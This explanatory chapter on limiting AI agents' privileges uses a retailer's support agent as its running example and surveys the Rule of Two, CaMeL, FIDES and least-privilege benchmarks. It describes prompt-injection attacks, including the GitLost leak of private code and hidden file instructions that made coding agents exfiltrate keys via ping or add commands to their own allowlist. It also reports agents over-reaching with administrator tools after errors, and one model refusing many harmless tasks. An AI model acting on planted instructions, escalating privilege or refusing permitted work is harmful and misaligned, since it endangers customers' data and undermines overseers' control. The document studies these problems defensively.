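These rules work best when the action is explicit in the tool call. A call to refund $40 on order 48213 contains everything the retailer needs to check. An agent that operates the retailer's admin website through the screen might instead click at a point 412 pixels across and 630 down. The click could issue a refund or close a window, depending on what is on the page at that moment.

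Christodorescu and colleagues therefore consider clicks and keystrokes too low a level for security rules. One solution they describe, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. A refund, for example, has to reach the server as a request containing the order and the amount, whatever the agent clicked. ceLLMate needs the website's developers to explain what each request means, and it doesn't cover desktop programs that work without a browser. Progent handles only text, so it can't restrict screen agents.

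A shell, the command line through which programmers control a computer, has a similar problem. CapScope's coding agent has separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, and their arguments name the file. Its fourth tool runs any shell command, given as a line of text. That line can start other programs that delete files or contact the internet. A rule that forbids the usual delete command doesn't stop a short script that does the same thing.

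Thakker therefore recommends listing the commands a coding agent may run, such as the project's build and test tools, and asking a person about everything else. Because even an approved test command can run code the agent has just written, he would also run the agent in a disposable environment that contains one repository and no credentials, with network access only to the hosts the project needs. He would enforce several of the limits in other systems, such as the firewall and the version-control service, so that they hold even if the agent gets around its command rules.

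The retailer can avoid most of this difficulty by giving its support agent a refund tool and no access to the admin website or a shell. If the software has only a graphical interface, the retailer would have to restrict the agent's account, for example by blocking refunds above $50.

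## Limiting which data an agent can combine

A policy check that evaluates each call separately can approve every step of a theft. The inbox attack that steals customers' addresses needs only the profile and email tools, and the agent has legitimate uses for both. The retailer therefore also has to limit which combinations of permissions an agent holds and which data it can combine in one session.

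### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can control;
- the ability to communicate externally.

An outside channel is easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image from the web or showing the user a link, because the web address can contain the data. One tool can also supply two of the three properties. The retailer's inbox holds both strangers' messages and other customers' private ones, so an agent with only the inbox and email tools has all three.

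Willison is suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile email had an independent 5% chance of evading detection, an attacker who sent twenty would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, builds on the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

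- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

A new session starts with an empty context. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session must not work autonomously, and that it needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The Rule of Two is broader than the trifecta because it also covers changes of state. If a hostile email gets the agent to pay a refund, the trifecta doesn't cover the attack because no data leaves the company. The Rule of Two covers it because the refund changes something in a sensitive system.

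Meta also allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session, as long as it never swaps back. For example, the retailer's agent could read a manufacturer's recall notice on the web while it has no customer data. The harness would then cut off the agent's web and email access before letting it open the orders of people who bought the stove. If the harness later restored that access, the agent's context would contain both the orders and any hostile instruction from the web page.

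### Removing one property from the inbox agent

Task (d), answering the inbox, has all three properties. Meta works through a similar email assistant, and its three solutions look like this at the retailer:

| Property removed | Design | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads only a form with an order number and a reason from a list | Customers can't describe an unusual problem |
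| Sensitive access | The agent sees one message at a time and no customer records | It can explain the returns policy but can't say where a parcel is |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent writes drafts, and an employee sends them | Someone has to read every draft |

Meta suggests removing untrusted input to a personal assistant by accepting messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. That doesn't suit a retailer, whose customers are nearly all strangers.

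Removing the agent's access to sensitive data requires restricting its inbox search as well as removing its lookup tools. If it could search the whole inbox, it could find other customers' messages and quote them in a reply.

Drafts are the safest choice for unusual messages, but a poor choice if used for every message. At 33 seconds each, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 300 drafts a day would take her nearly three hours, and approval fatigue would probably set in. The screen that shows a draft also mustn't load images from the web, since that could leak data before she decides whether to approve the draft.

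The retailer can better handle routine questions by having the harness restrict the agent to looking up the sender's orders and replying to the sender. A hostile message can then obtain only the attacker's own orders. All three properties are still present, so this design depends on the policy check counting as reliable validation. It also depends on the harness authenticating the sender, because an attacker could otherwise pose as a customer.

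### Pairs that can still cause harm

Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe. An agent with both can do harm without any private data. For example, if it reads product reviews and posts to the retailer's public account, a planted review could lead it to announce a false recall. Willison added that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

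An agent with untrusted input and sensitive access can mislead the people who rely on it. Even if it only summarises complaints for an employee, a hostile email could make it report that a manager has approved a refund, and the employee might then pay it. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against such misinformation, which the company counts among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection. However, the severity depends on what the employee does with the summary.

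The remaining pair is sensitive access and the power to make changes. The retailer's bulk update has only these two properties if an employee writes the request, so the rule would let it run without supervision, even though it put a wrong deadline on 3,000 orders without any attacker. Meta says the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. It also warns that a user may blindly confirm a request, and that the rule suits background jobs poorly because there may be no one to approve their actions.

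*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. This matters if the agent keeps notes between sessions. A hostile email could get it to save a note saying that a certain customer's refunds need no checks. In a later session with the refund tool but no inbox, the agent could then read that note. Each session seems to have only two properties, but the note brings the attacker's text into the later one. The retailer should treat saved notes as untrusted unless it knows where their content came from.

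The Rule of Two is therefore good at identifying agents that need more protection, but an agent that satisfies it can still be unsafe.

### Private code in a public comment

In July 2026 Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, showed the whole trifecta at work in GitHub, a widely used service that hosts software projects in public and private repositories. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes GitHub's new Agentic Workflows feature, which uses AI to automate work on these projects. Noma Labs found that an outsider could get the agent to reveal private data by posting an issue (a public report or request) on a public repository. The agent read a private repository and pasted its contents into a public comment, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*.

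Each of the three permissions has an ordinary use. An agent that handles issues has to read them and may need to comment on them, and some jobs require access to private code. The leak required all three at once. A narrower credential would have prevented it, as it would have prevented the earlier attack through a public repository.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents the fault as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. Both descriptions can be true. Noma, which sells AI security, says that no code change can fix the flaw, and a patch can't make a model immune to planted instructions. But an organisation can remove the access that makes those instructions harmful, and GitHub could warn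 customers who set up this combination. When the story broke, The Next Web reported that GitHub hadn't documented the problem.

### Using data outside its context

Combining data can be wrong even without an attack or a leak. Suppose an employee asks the agent to write personalized promotional emails. In the returns records, the agent finds a customer who sent back running shoes because her feet had swollen during pregnancy. It writes to congratulate her and suggests a wider pair. The employee and the agent both had permission to read the record, and the email went only to the customer. But she gave that reason to get a refund, and she would be right to object to its use in marketing.

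Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. In her view, people's privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the context in which they shared it. She describes each flow by the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it is shared. Here the subject and the information stayed the same, but the recipient changed from the refunds team to marketing, and the terms on which the customer had shared the information no longer held. A record can therefore be appropriate to use for billing but not for marketing, a difference that the label "private" doesn't capture on its own.

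The theory is harder to apply when norms are unwritten or people disagree about them. Nissenbaum starts from the established norms but accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the context better. Someone at the retailer still has to make that judgment and write it down.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of these limits law. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with them. The principle of data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. The GDPR allows some reuse, and whether a new purpose is compatible depends on factors such as its link to the original one and the consequences for the person. But customers can object to direct marketing at any time, and health data has extra protection.

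The retailer can turn these principles into rules by deciding which fields each purpose may use:

| Field | Parcel enquiry | Refund | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping status | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount paid | No | Yes | No |
| Reason for return | No | Yes | No |
| Email address | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer has agreed |

The harness assigns each execution path one purpose, and the database returns only the fields allowed for that purpose. The model must not choose the purpose, because a misled model could select "refund" during another task and receive the refund fields. These limits also mean that an attacker who injects a prompt during a parcel enquiry can't extract fields the agent never received.

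### Filtering records before the model reads them

Many agents answer questions by searching a company's records and adding the best matches to the model's context. The search software often uses a credential that can read every record, so the matches may include some that the user isn't allowed to see. The company could tell the model not to reveal those records, but the model may still quote them by mistake, use them to work out an answer, or follow an injected instruction to reveal them. The search software should therefore filter them out before adding matches to the context.

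The software should also apply the filter before it ranks the results. Suppose a customer asks about a late tent delivery, and eight of the ten best matches concern other people's orders. She gets only two results if the software ranks first, but filtering first lets it fill all ten places with records she may read. The filter also has to use current permissions, because a search index that copied everyone's permissions last week might still show salaries to someone who left the payroll team yesterday.

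Sometimes it isn't obvious whose access rights should apply. Under the rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a person may read combined data only if she may read every source. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. By the same rule, an agent that answers in a group chat should use only documents that everyone in the chat may read.

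For the support inbox, the filter should use the access rights of the person who wrote each message, because the employee who started the job is allowed to read every order.

Filtering can't protect data that the user is entitled to read. An assistant that manages an employee's mailbox has to open her private messages, and a stranger can send her an email meant to make the assistant act against her interests.

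### Separating reading from acting

Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023 to deal with this. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools. It never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output in variables, and the privileged model can specify where to use a variable without reading its contents. Hostile text can still spoil a summary, but it can't make the quarantined model send an email.

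A simpler measure is to remove untrusted text from the context once the agent has finished with it. In an example Willison describes, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes the answer. The retailer could extract an order number from an email, delete the email and write the reply from the order record. The reply couldn't address anything else the customer said, so this works only for simple questions.

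### How CaMeL tracks provenance

In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published CaMeL, a system that extends the Dual LLM pattern with a fixed plan and checks on the data. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that CaMeL ended two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution to prompt injection.

Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to answer the newest support message with the status of the order it mentions. The privileged model sees her request and the tool descriptions but not the message. It writes a short program:

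1. Read the newest message.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number.
3. Look up that order.
4. Have the quarantined model write a reply from the message and the order.
5. Send the reply to the message's sender.

An interpreter, software that runs the program line by line, then carries out these steps. If the message contains an instruction to look up a hundred customers, the steps won't include that lookup, because the model that writes them never reads the message.

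A fixed plan isn't enough, however, because an attacker can still change the data that moves through it. She might ask about order 48214, which belongs to her neighbour. The program would run exactly as planned and send her the neighbour's order. CaMeL therefore keeps a record of the provenance of every value and of who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. In this case the record might be:

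| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The sender | Support staff and the sender |
| Order number | The message | Support staff and the sender |
| Order record | The database, using the order number | Support staff and the neighbour |
| Reply | The message and the order record | Support staff |

The reply combines two sources, and only support staff may read both. Before step 5, a policy checks whether the recipient may read both sources. The recipient is the person who sent the request, and she may not, so the interpreter blocks the email. If she had asked about her own order, she could have read both sources, and the reply would have gone out.

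The policy checks who receives the reply but not whether it is true. A customer could still write a message that leads the quarantined model to promise her a $400 refund on her own order. She can also influence which parts of a plan run. If the program offers a $10 voucher whenever a message contains a complaint, anyone can get a voucher by complaining.

The tracking can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program marks a message "normal" and changes this to "urgent" if the text mentions an injury. If the text mentions no injury, "normal" may keep its trusted label, even though the message determined the outcome. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report this weakness in both CaMeL's interpreter and their own extension.

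*CaMeLoT*, a later version, adds temporal logic, a formal way to state what must or must not happen over time, so software can verify a plan before it runs.

### CaMeL's cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to evaluate AgenTRIM and Progent, while completing a comparable share of tasks. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this type reduce task completion by up to 30%.

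Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised sub-agents under a coordinating agent, and ran CaMeL on every agent. They set no policies on who may read what, so the results show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. They ran 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks for each model.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
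|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark's setting resembles an attack. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

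CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed but prevented nearly all of the many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With GPT-5.5, it lowered task completion by 13 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded even without it. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can adapt, so these results don't show that a company can rely on a better model alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model tested. The loss of tasks is easier to justify for an agent that handles thousands of customers' records than for one that books meeting rooms.

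Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to write its program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that learns that a parcel is missing can decide to look up the refund rules, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allowed for it.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked at the boundary between agents. At the retailer, a coordinating agent might store a hostile email in a variable without its planning model reading it, then insert the text into an instruction to a refund agent. The refund agent treats the coordinator's instructions as trusted, so its privileged model reads the attacker's words and uses them to plan, even though both agents have followed CaMeL's rules.

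Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL by Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool's result, and data is passed along with a record of its provenance. No attacks against it succeeded. With Multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 24.7%. Claude Fable 5 scored one point lower than it did with ordinary CaMeL.

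### FIDES and plans that can change

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model revise its plan as it works. The model sees results from trusted sources directly, while the harness hides untrusted ones in variables. If the model opens one of these variables, the whole session becomes untrusted, and policies block consequential actions such as payments. Like CaMeL, FIDES can also restrict information to its permitted readers.

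A plan sometimes depends on the content of an untrusted message. In the design by Costa and colleagues, the planning model can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the message, such as whether it requests a refund. A single yes or no can't carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy may allow the session to continue as trusted. The attacker still controls the answer, so the retailer has to be willing to accept whatever action follows a "yes".

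Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without using this yes-or-no feature. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. No attacks succeeded against either agent with policies on. This table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
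|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text let the agent complete many tasks that the policies alone would have blocked, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Some failures were unavoidable because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid when the file is untrusted.

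FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A retailer can't do the same because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. If it marks product reviews as trusted and an attacker plants an instruction in one, the policies won't stop the attack. FIDES also controls only direct flows of data. For example, if the agent emails a supplier only when a customer's private record contains a complaint, the supplier can infer the complaint from receiving the email.

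Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that earlier tests exaggerated how much these systems reduce task completion. The tests compared an agent that worked alone under strict policies with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve each consequential action. With o3-mini and no human approvals, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid steps the policies would block.

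Prudentia also lets the user endorse untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over the completed tasks, compared with 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES.

These counts are based on the assumption that people would stop every malicious action they were asked to approve, which the experiments on human approval contradict. A careless endorsement is also worse than a careless approval, because the user's one decision lets every job in the email run, including a hostile eleventh job if the email contains one.

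The retailer's inbox doesn't need this much flexibility. Most messages ask about the sender's own order, so the retailer's developers can write the five-step program themselves, add the check on readers and test it like any other code. They can send the remaining messages to an agent that only writes drafts. A general assistant that works through an employee's mailbox has no such routine task, so the retailer would need something like FIDES for it, including accurate labels on everything the assistant can read.

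## The argument for least privilege

Hiding tools, checking calls and filtering data are all ways to apply least privilege, and each adds expense or delay, or reduces the number of tasks completed. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Fewer programs also hold any given privilege, so there are fewer to examine if someone misuses it.

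One of their examples is an airline whose reservation clerks can book and cancel seats for passengers they can name, but can't print the full passenger list. If the police ask for the list, the request has to go to a manager with the authority to decide. The airline can set this limit without suspecting its clerks of wrongdoing.

For an AI agent, the argument has five premises:

1. A general-purpose model's abilities are not confined to its assigned job.
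2. Nobody can rely on the model to leave unneeded privilege unused.
3. Limits outside the model hold whatever the model decides.
4. People or software can know a task's needs well enough to set those limits.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the usefulness lost.

If all five are true, an agent should hold only the privilege its current task needs.

### A model can do more than its job

Giving a parcel-tracking script a credential that could delete every order is careless, but the script contains no delete command, so the extra privilege does no harm until someone changes the code or exploits a bug. An agent with the same credential has no such code to confine it. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that with a language model, security engineers have no fixed program to analyse, because the model "represents all possible programs at once". The retailer's support assistant can also write database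 queries, and an unusual message from a customer might lead it to do so.

People have general abilities too. A support employee may know how to write database queries, and the retailer trusts her to stick to her job, but it probably still doesn't give her the database password. Still, the comparison shows that a model's broad ability is dangerous only if the model might use it in the wrong place, which is the second premise.

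The retailer could also use a narrower model, such as one that only chooses a refund reason from a short list. That model couldn't delete orders, but only because the code around it accepts nothing else. Training a model only on support conversations would be a weaker limit, since the model would still have to read whatever customers write and decide which tools to call.

### How often agents use privilege they don't need

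*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ToolPrivBench, the 544 scenarios later used to test the least-privilege instruction. Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three high-privilege ones, and two models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six can finish the job. The ordinary tools fail only on the first call, and the high-privilege tools do not fail.

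The agent has five turns, and it over-reaches if it uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The first enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry. The model, Qwen3-4B, instead called an administrator's tool that bypasses the usual enrolment constraints.

Six of the eleven models tested over-reached in more than 30% of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the worst at 64.9%. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, stayed below 10%. Most models were especially likely to choose tools that used administrator powers or skipped a safety check, and less likely to choose tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

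Temporary failures made over-reach much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool in 53 scenarios, and in 48 of them it did so after a failure. It had tried one ordinary tool in 13 of those 48 and two in the other 35.

Real tools fail much less often than the benchmark's, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often agents over-reach in ordinary work. When Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026, Qwen3-8B over-reached in 56.6% of scenarios, but with the failures removed it used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1%. But failures come in clusters. If the retailer's refund service went down, every agent that needed it would get an error at about the same time, and many might look for another way to move money.

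### Training agents to use less privilege

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably prevent over-reach. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more of those requests afterwards, but over-reach fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is understandable, because enrolling a student is a harmless request with nothing to refuse, and the mistake is in the choice of tool.

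Training models to avoid unnecessary privilege worked better. The researchers first trained models on 1,994 worked examples, then had them practise on about 1,200 new scenarios. A model scored 1 for finishing with only ordinary tools and −1 for using a high-privilege tool too early. Over-reach fell from 64.9% to 27.0% in Qwen3-8B. Two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and the one with the lower rate reasons before it answers. The models kept nearly all of their general ability, with the largest drop being from 79.4 to 76.1 on a test of tool use.

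In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained another small model and reduced its use of excess authority by 7 percentage points in a 400-task study. They recommend this training as an extra control and say it "does not replace permission gates and sandboxing". That seems right, since Qwen3-8B still overreached in about a quarter of scenarios after training.

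### What the original measure missed

The October follow-up tested eight models. Parkinson and colleagues criticised how the original study counted over-reach. Under that measure, using a high-privilege tool doesn't count as over-reach if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once. But the high-privilege tool is still unnecessary, because every ordinary tool works on the second call.

The follow-up therefore also counted every scenario in which an agent used a high-privilege tool at any point. The table shows both measures for the five larger models, with and without labels stating each tool's privilege level.

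| Model | Over-reach, no labels | Over-reach, labels | Any high-privilege use, no labels | Any high-privilege use, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 62.9% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 87.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Kimi K2.5 over-reached in fewer than one in five scenarios by the original measure, but it used an unnecessary high-privilege tool in nearly nine in ten.

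Labels reduced over-reach most in Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points. But they mostly delayed escalation, so that model's total use of high-privilege tools fell by only about 4 points. With both labels and the instruction, the share of scenarios it completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, the largest gain of any model.

The broader count is more relevant to the case for least privilege, which depends on how often agents use privilege they don't need. The original measure is still defensible as a test of whether an agent behaves appropriately, since an employee who has seen three systems fail might reasonably turn to the administrator's console.

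The same gap may make the training results look better than they are. The training gave a small reward, 0.3, to an agent that tried every ordinary tool once and then escalated. Finishing with ordinary tools earned more, but some of the fall to 27.0% could still come from agents delaying escalation.

### Whether better models make restriction unnecessary

Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-reached in only 1.5% of scenarios in the follow-up, and neither study tested the newest frontier models, which may over-reach even less. If models keep improving, they might use unneeded privileges so rarely that removing those privileges becomes unnecessary.

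Suppose a future model misuses a tool it doesn't need in one task out of a thousand, and the retailer's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day. The retailer should expect about one misuse a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. It might reasonably accept that rate if each misuse costs $40, but not if the tool deletes customer records. A low misuse rate therefore makes restriction unnecessary only where the retailer can tolerate the remaining failures.

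A rate measured in one setting may also not hold in another. As a control, Parkinson and colleagues added a note unrelated to privilege, about typical response time, to each tool's description. Claude's use of high-privilege tools rose from 7.9% to 17.1% of scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B over-reached in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the follow-up. The two studies ran the model differently, and in the follow-up it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

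With both labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 never over-reached by the original measure in 544 scenarios, but this result shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate on similar tasks is below about 0.55%. It still used a high-privilege tool in 2.4% of scenarios after trying all the ordinary tools.

Claude showed restraint but finished few tasks, because it usually stopped after the errors, often saying that it had deliberately avoided the high-privilege tools. Stopping is safe, but the retailer will probably want an agent that retries. A more persistent agent needn't be less careful, since the instruction raised Claude's completion rate from 19.9% to 32.0% while reducing its use of high-privilege tools.

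None of these scenarios included an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model which denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still leaves attackers the other 1%. A low average on harmless tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to people who search for that 1%.

Better models therefore weaken the second premise for low-stakes, reversible actions on trusted input. But a low rate of misuse does not rule misuse out, which still matters when the harm could be severe or irreversible, or when strangers write the text the agent reads.

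### Limits outside the model

Withholding a credential does provide a guarantee, at least in principle. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given, however capable it is. If the credential for the retailer's lookup agent only allows it to read orders, the database will reject a refund whether the model is confused, under attack or has generated a good reason for issuing one.

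However, the limit itself is software, and software has flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that tests of many general-purpose systems had all found ways to access data without authorisation. They explained that this is hard to prevent because a designer has to show that every threat has been anticipated, while an attacker needs only one that was missed. In 2026 agents got past limits that their developers had intended to hold, so the third premise is true only where enforcement is sound. Better models may make sound enforcement harder, because an agent that is good at finding bugs can find them in its own restrictions.

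Christodorescu and colleagues describe two attacks that got past such limits. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it allowed `ping`, which tests a connection, without asking. Instructions hidden in a file got the agent to read secret keys and include them in the web address it was testing. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. The other attack worked because Amp, a coding agent made by Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings. Hidden instructions got it to add commands to the list it could run automatically.

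Parkinson and colleagues say the guarantees of their proposal for elastic least privilege depend on four conditions. Every route by which the agent can act must pass through the component that issues credentials. The authority the agent always holds must itself be safe, the labels on tools and data must be correct, and credentials must expire or be revocable on time. They consider the first condition the most demanding, because a tool may hold credentials that the issuer has no record of.

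These conditions are hard to meet, but flaws in code are easier to manage than flaws in a model's judgment. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line and checking every access. They also advised refusing access by default, because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually keeps someone from doing her job, and she complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access may cause a leak that nobody notices.

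An engineer can read the retailer's four refund rules in a few minutes. If she finds that the code doesn't count earlier refunds, she can fix it, and the bug won't return however a customer words a message. Retraining a model would only make the same mistake less likely.

The retailer can also benefit from both kinds of protection. If the model attempts an unneeded refund in one conversation out of 100, and a bug lets one in 100 of those attempts through, only one conversation in 10,000 ends in a wrong payment. This calculation works for accidents, which are roughly independent of the bug, but not for an attacker who knows about the bug and targets it.

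### Knowing what a task needs

Companies usually give employees access according to their role, because changing a person's permissions for every new task is impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that agents no longer need role-based access. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

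Permissions set for each task can also be more precise than permissions set for a role. *SkillScope* (2026), a system that restricts agents' add-on skills, is based on the observation that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. At the retailer, emailing an order record is appropriate when a customer asks for a copy of her receipt, but not when she asks about opening hours.

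The text of a task is often too vague to estimate what access the agent will need. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses GitLab, a service for software projects, and asks an agent to comment on issue 745 to say that the work is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. But if the developer asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent may discover that the issue depends on another one and that a useful summary should cover both. Even careful estimates will sometimes be wrong, because some needs emerge only during the task.

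An attacker can also exploit the estimate. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may request broader permissions than the user intended. Progent reduces this risk by writing the rules before the agent reads anything from outside, but the user's own request may still contain an attacker's text if she has pasted in an email.

The fourth premise requires only that someone can know the needs "well enough", which is much easier than predicting them exactly. The retailer only has to know that answering a question about a parcel never requires a bulk update, not which records an agent will read to answer it.

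Many existing permissions are also so broad that a rough estimate of what is needed would be enough to remove most of the excess. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. These figures are not specific to AI agents, but agents often run on the same accounts and services.

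*PRISM* (2026) tests how well software can predict which privileges a new task needs. Its system learns a set of roles from records of earlier tasks and tries to limit each role to the privileges those tasks required. A router then assigns each new task to a role using only the task's description. This reduced the authority in each role by 78.3%, and the system predicted the necessary privileges with 88.7% accuracy.

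An accuracy figure combines two kinds of error that have very different consequences. Granting an unneeded privilege creates a risk of mistakes and attacks, while withholding a needed one stops the task. Because about one prediction in nine is wrong, an agent would need some way to request more access.

The fourth premise is therefore strongest for tasks that a company repeats. The retailer can list by hand what its four tasks need and correct the list when something fails. For an assistant that accepts any request, the retailer can be confident only about what to rule out. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a promising addition, a model that asks the user to clarify a vague task before it sets the permissions. The user would have to answer more questions, but could do so before the agent had read any hostile text.

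### Harm avoided and usefulness lost

With its restricted roles, *PRISM* completed 78.2% of tasks and cut the "blast radius", the damage a hijacked agent could do, to 15.9% of what it was with full access. To see whether that is a good trade, suppose the restrictions caused every one of the failed tasks. This is the worst case, since some would probably have failed anyway. Let V be the value of a completed task, q the chance that an attacker takes over the agent during a task, and D the damage with full access. If damage is proportional to the blast radius, the restrictions are worthwhile when

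q × 0.841 × D > 0.218 × V

If a completed task is worth $5 and attackers succeed in one task out of 10,000, D has to be above about $13,000. A theft of thousands of customers' addresses could easily cost more than that, but a wrong parcel status wouldn't. If employees can finish the blocked tasks for an extra $1 each, the retailer loses $1 per blocked task instead of $5, and the threshold falls to about $2,600.

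The least certain number is q. The retailer would see blocked tasks every day, but it might go years without a successful attack and never learn how many the restrictions prevented, which makes removing them tempting. Restrictions can also prevent a lot of legitimate work. CaMeL roughly halved the number of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed, and one setting of Risk-Aware Causal Gating blocked half of the legitimate high-risk tasks.

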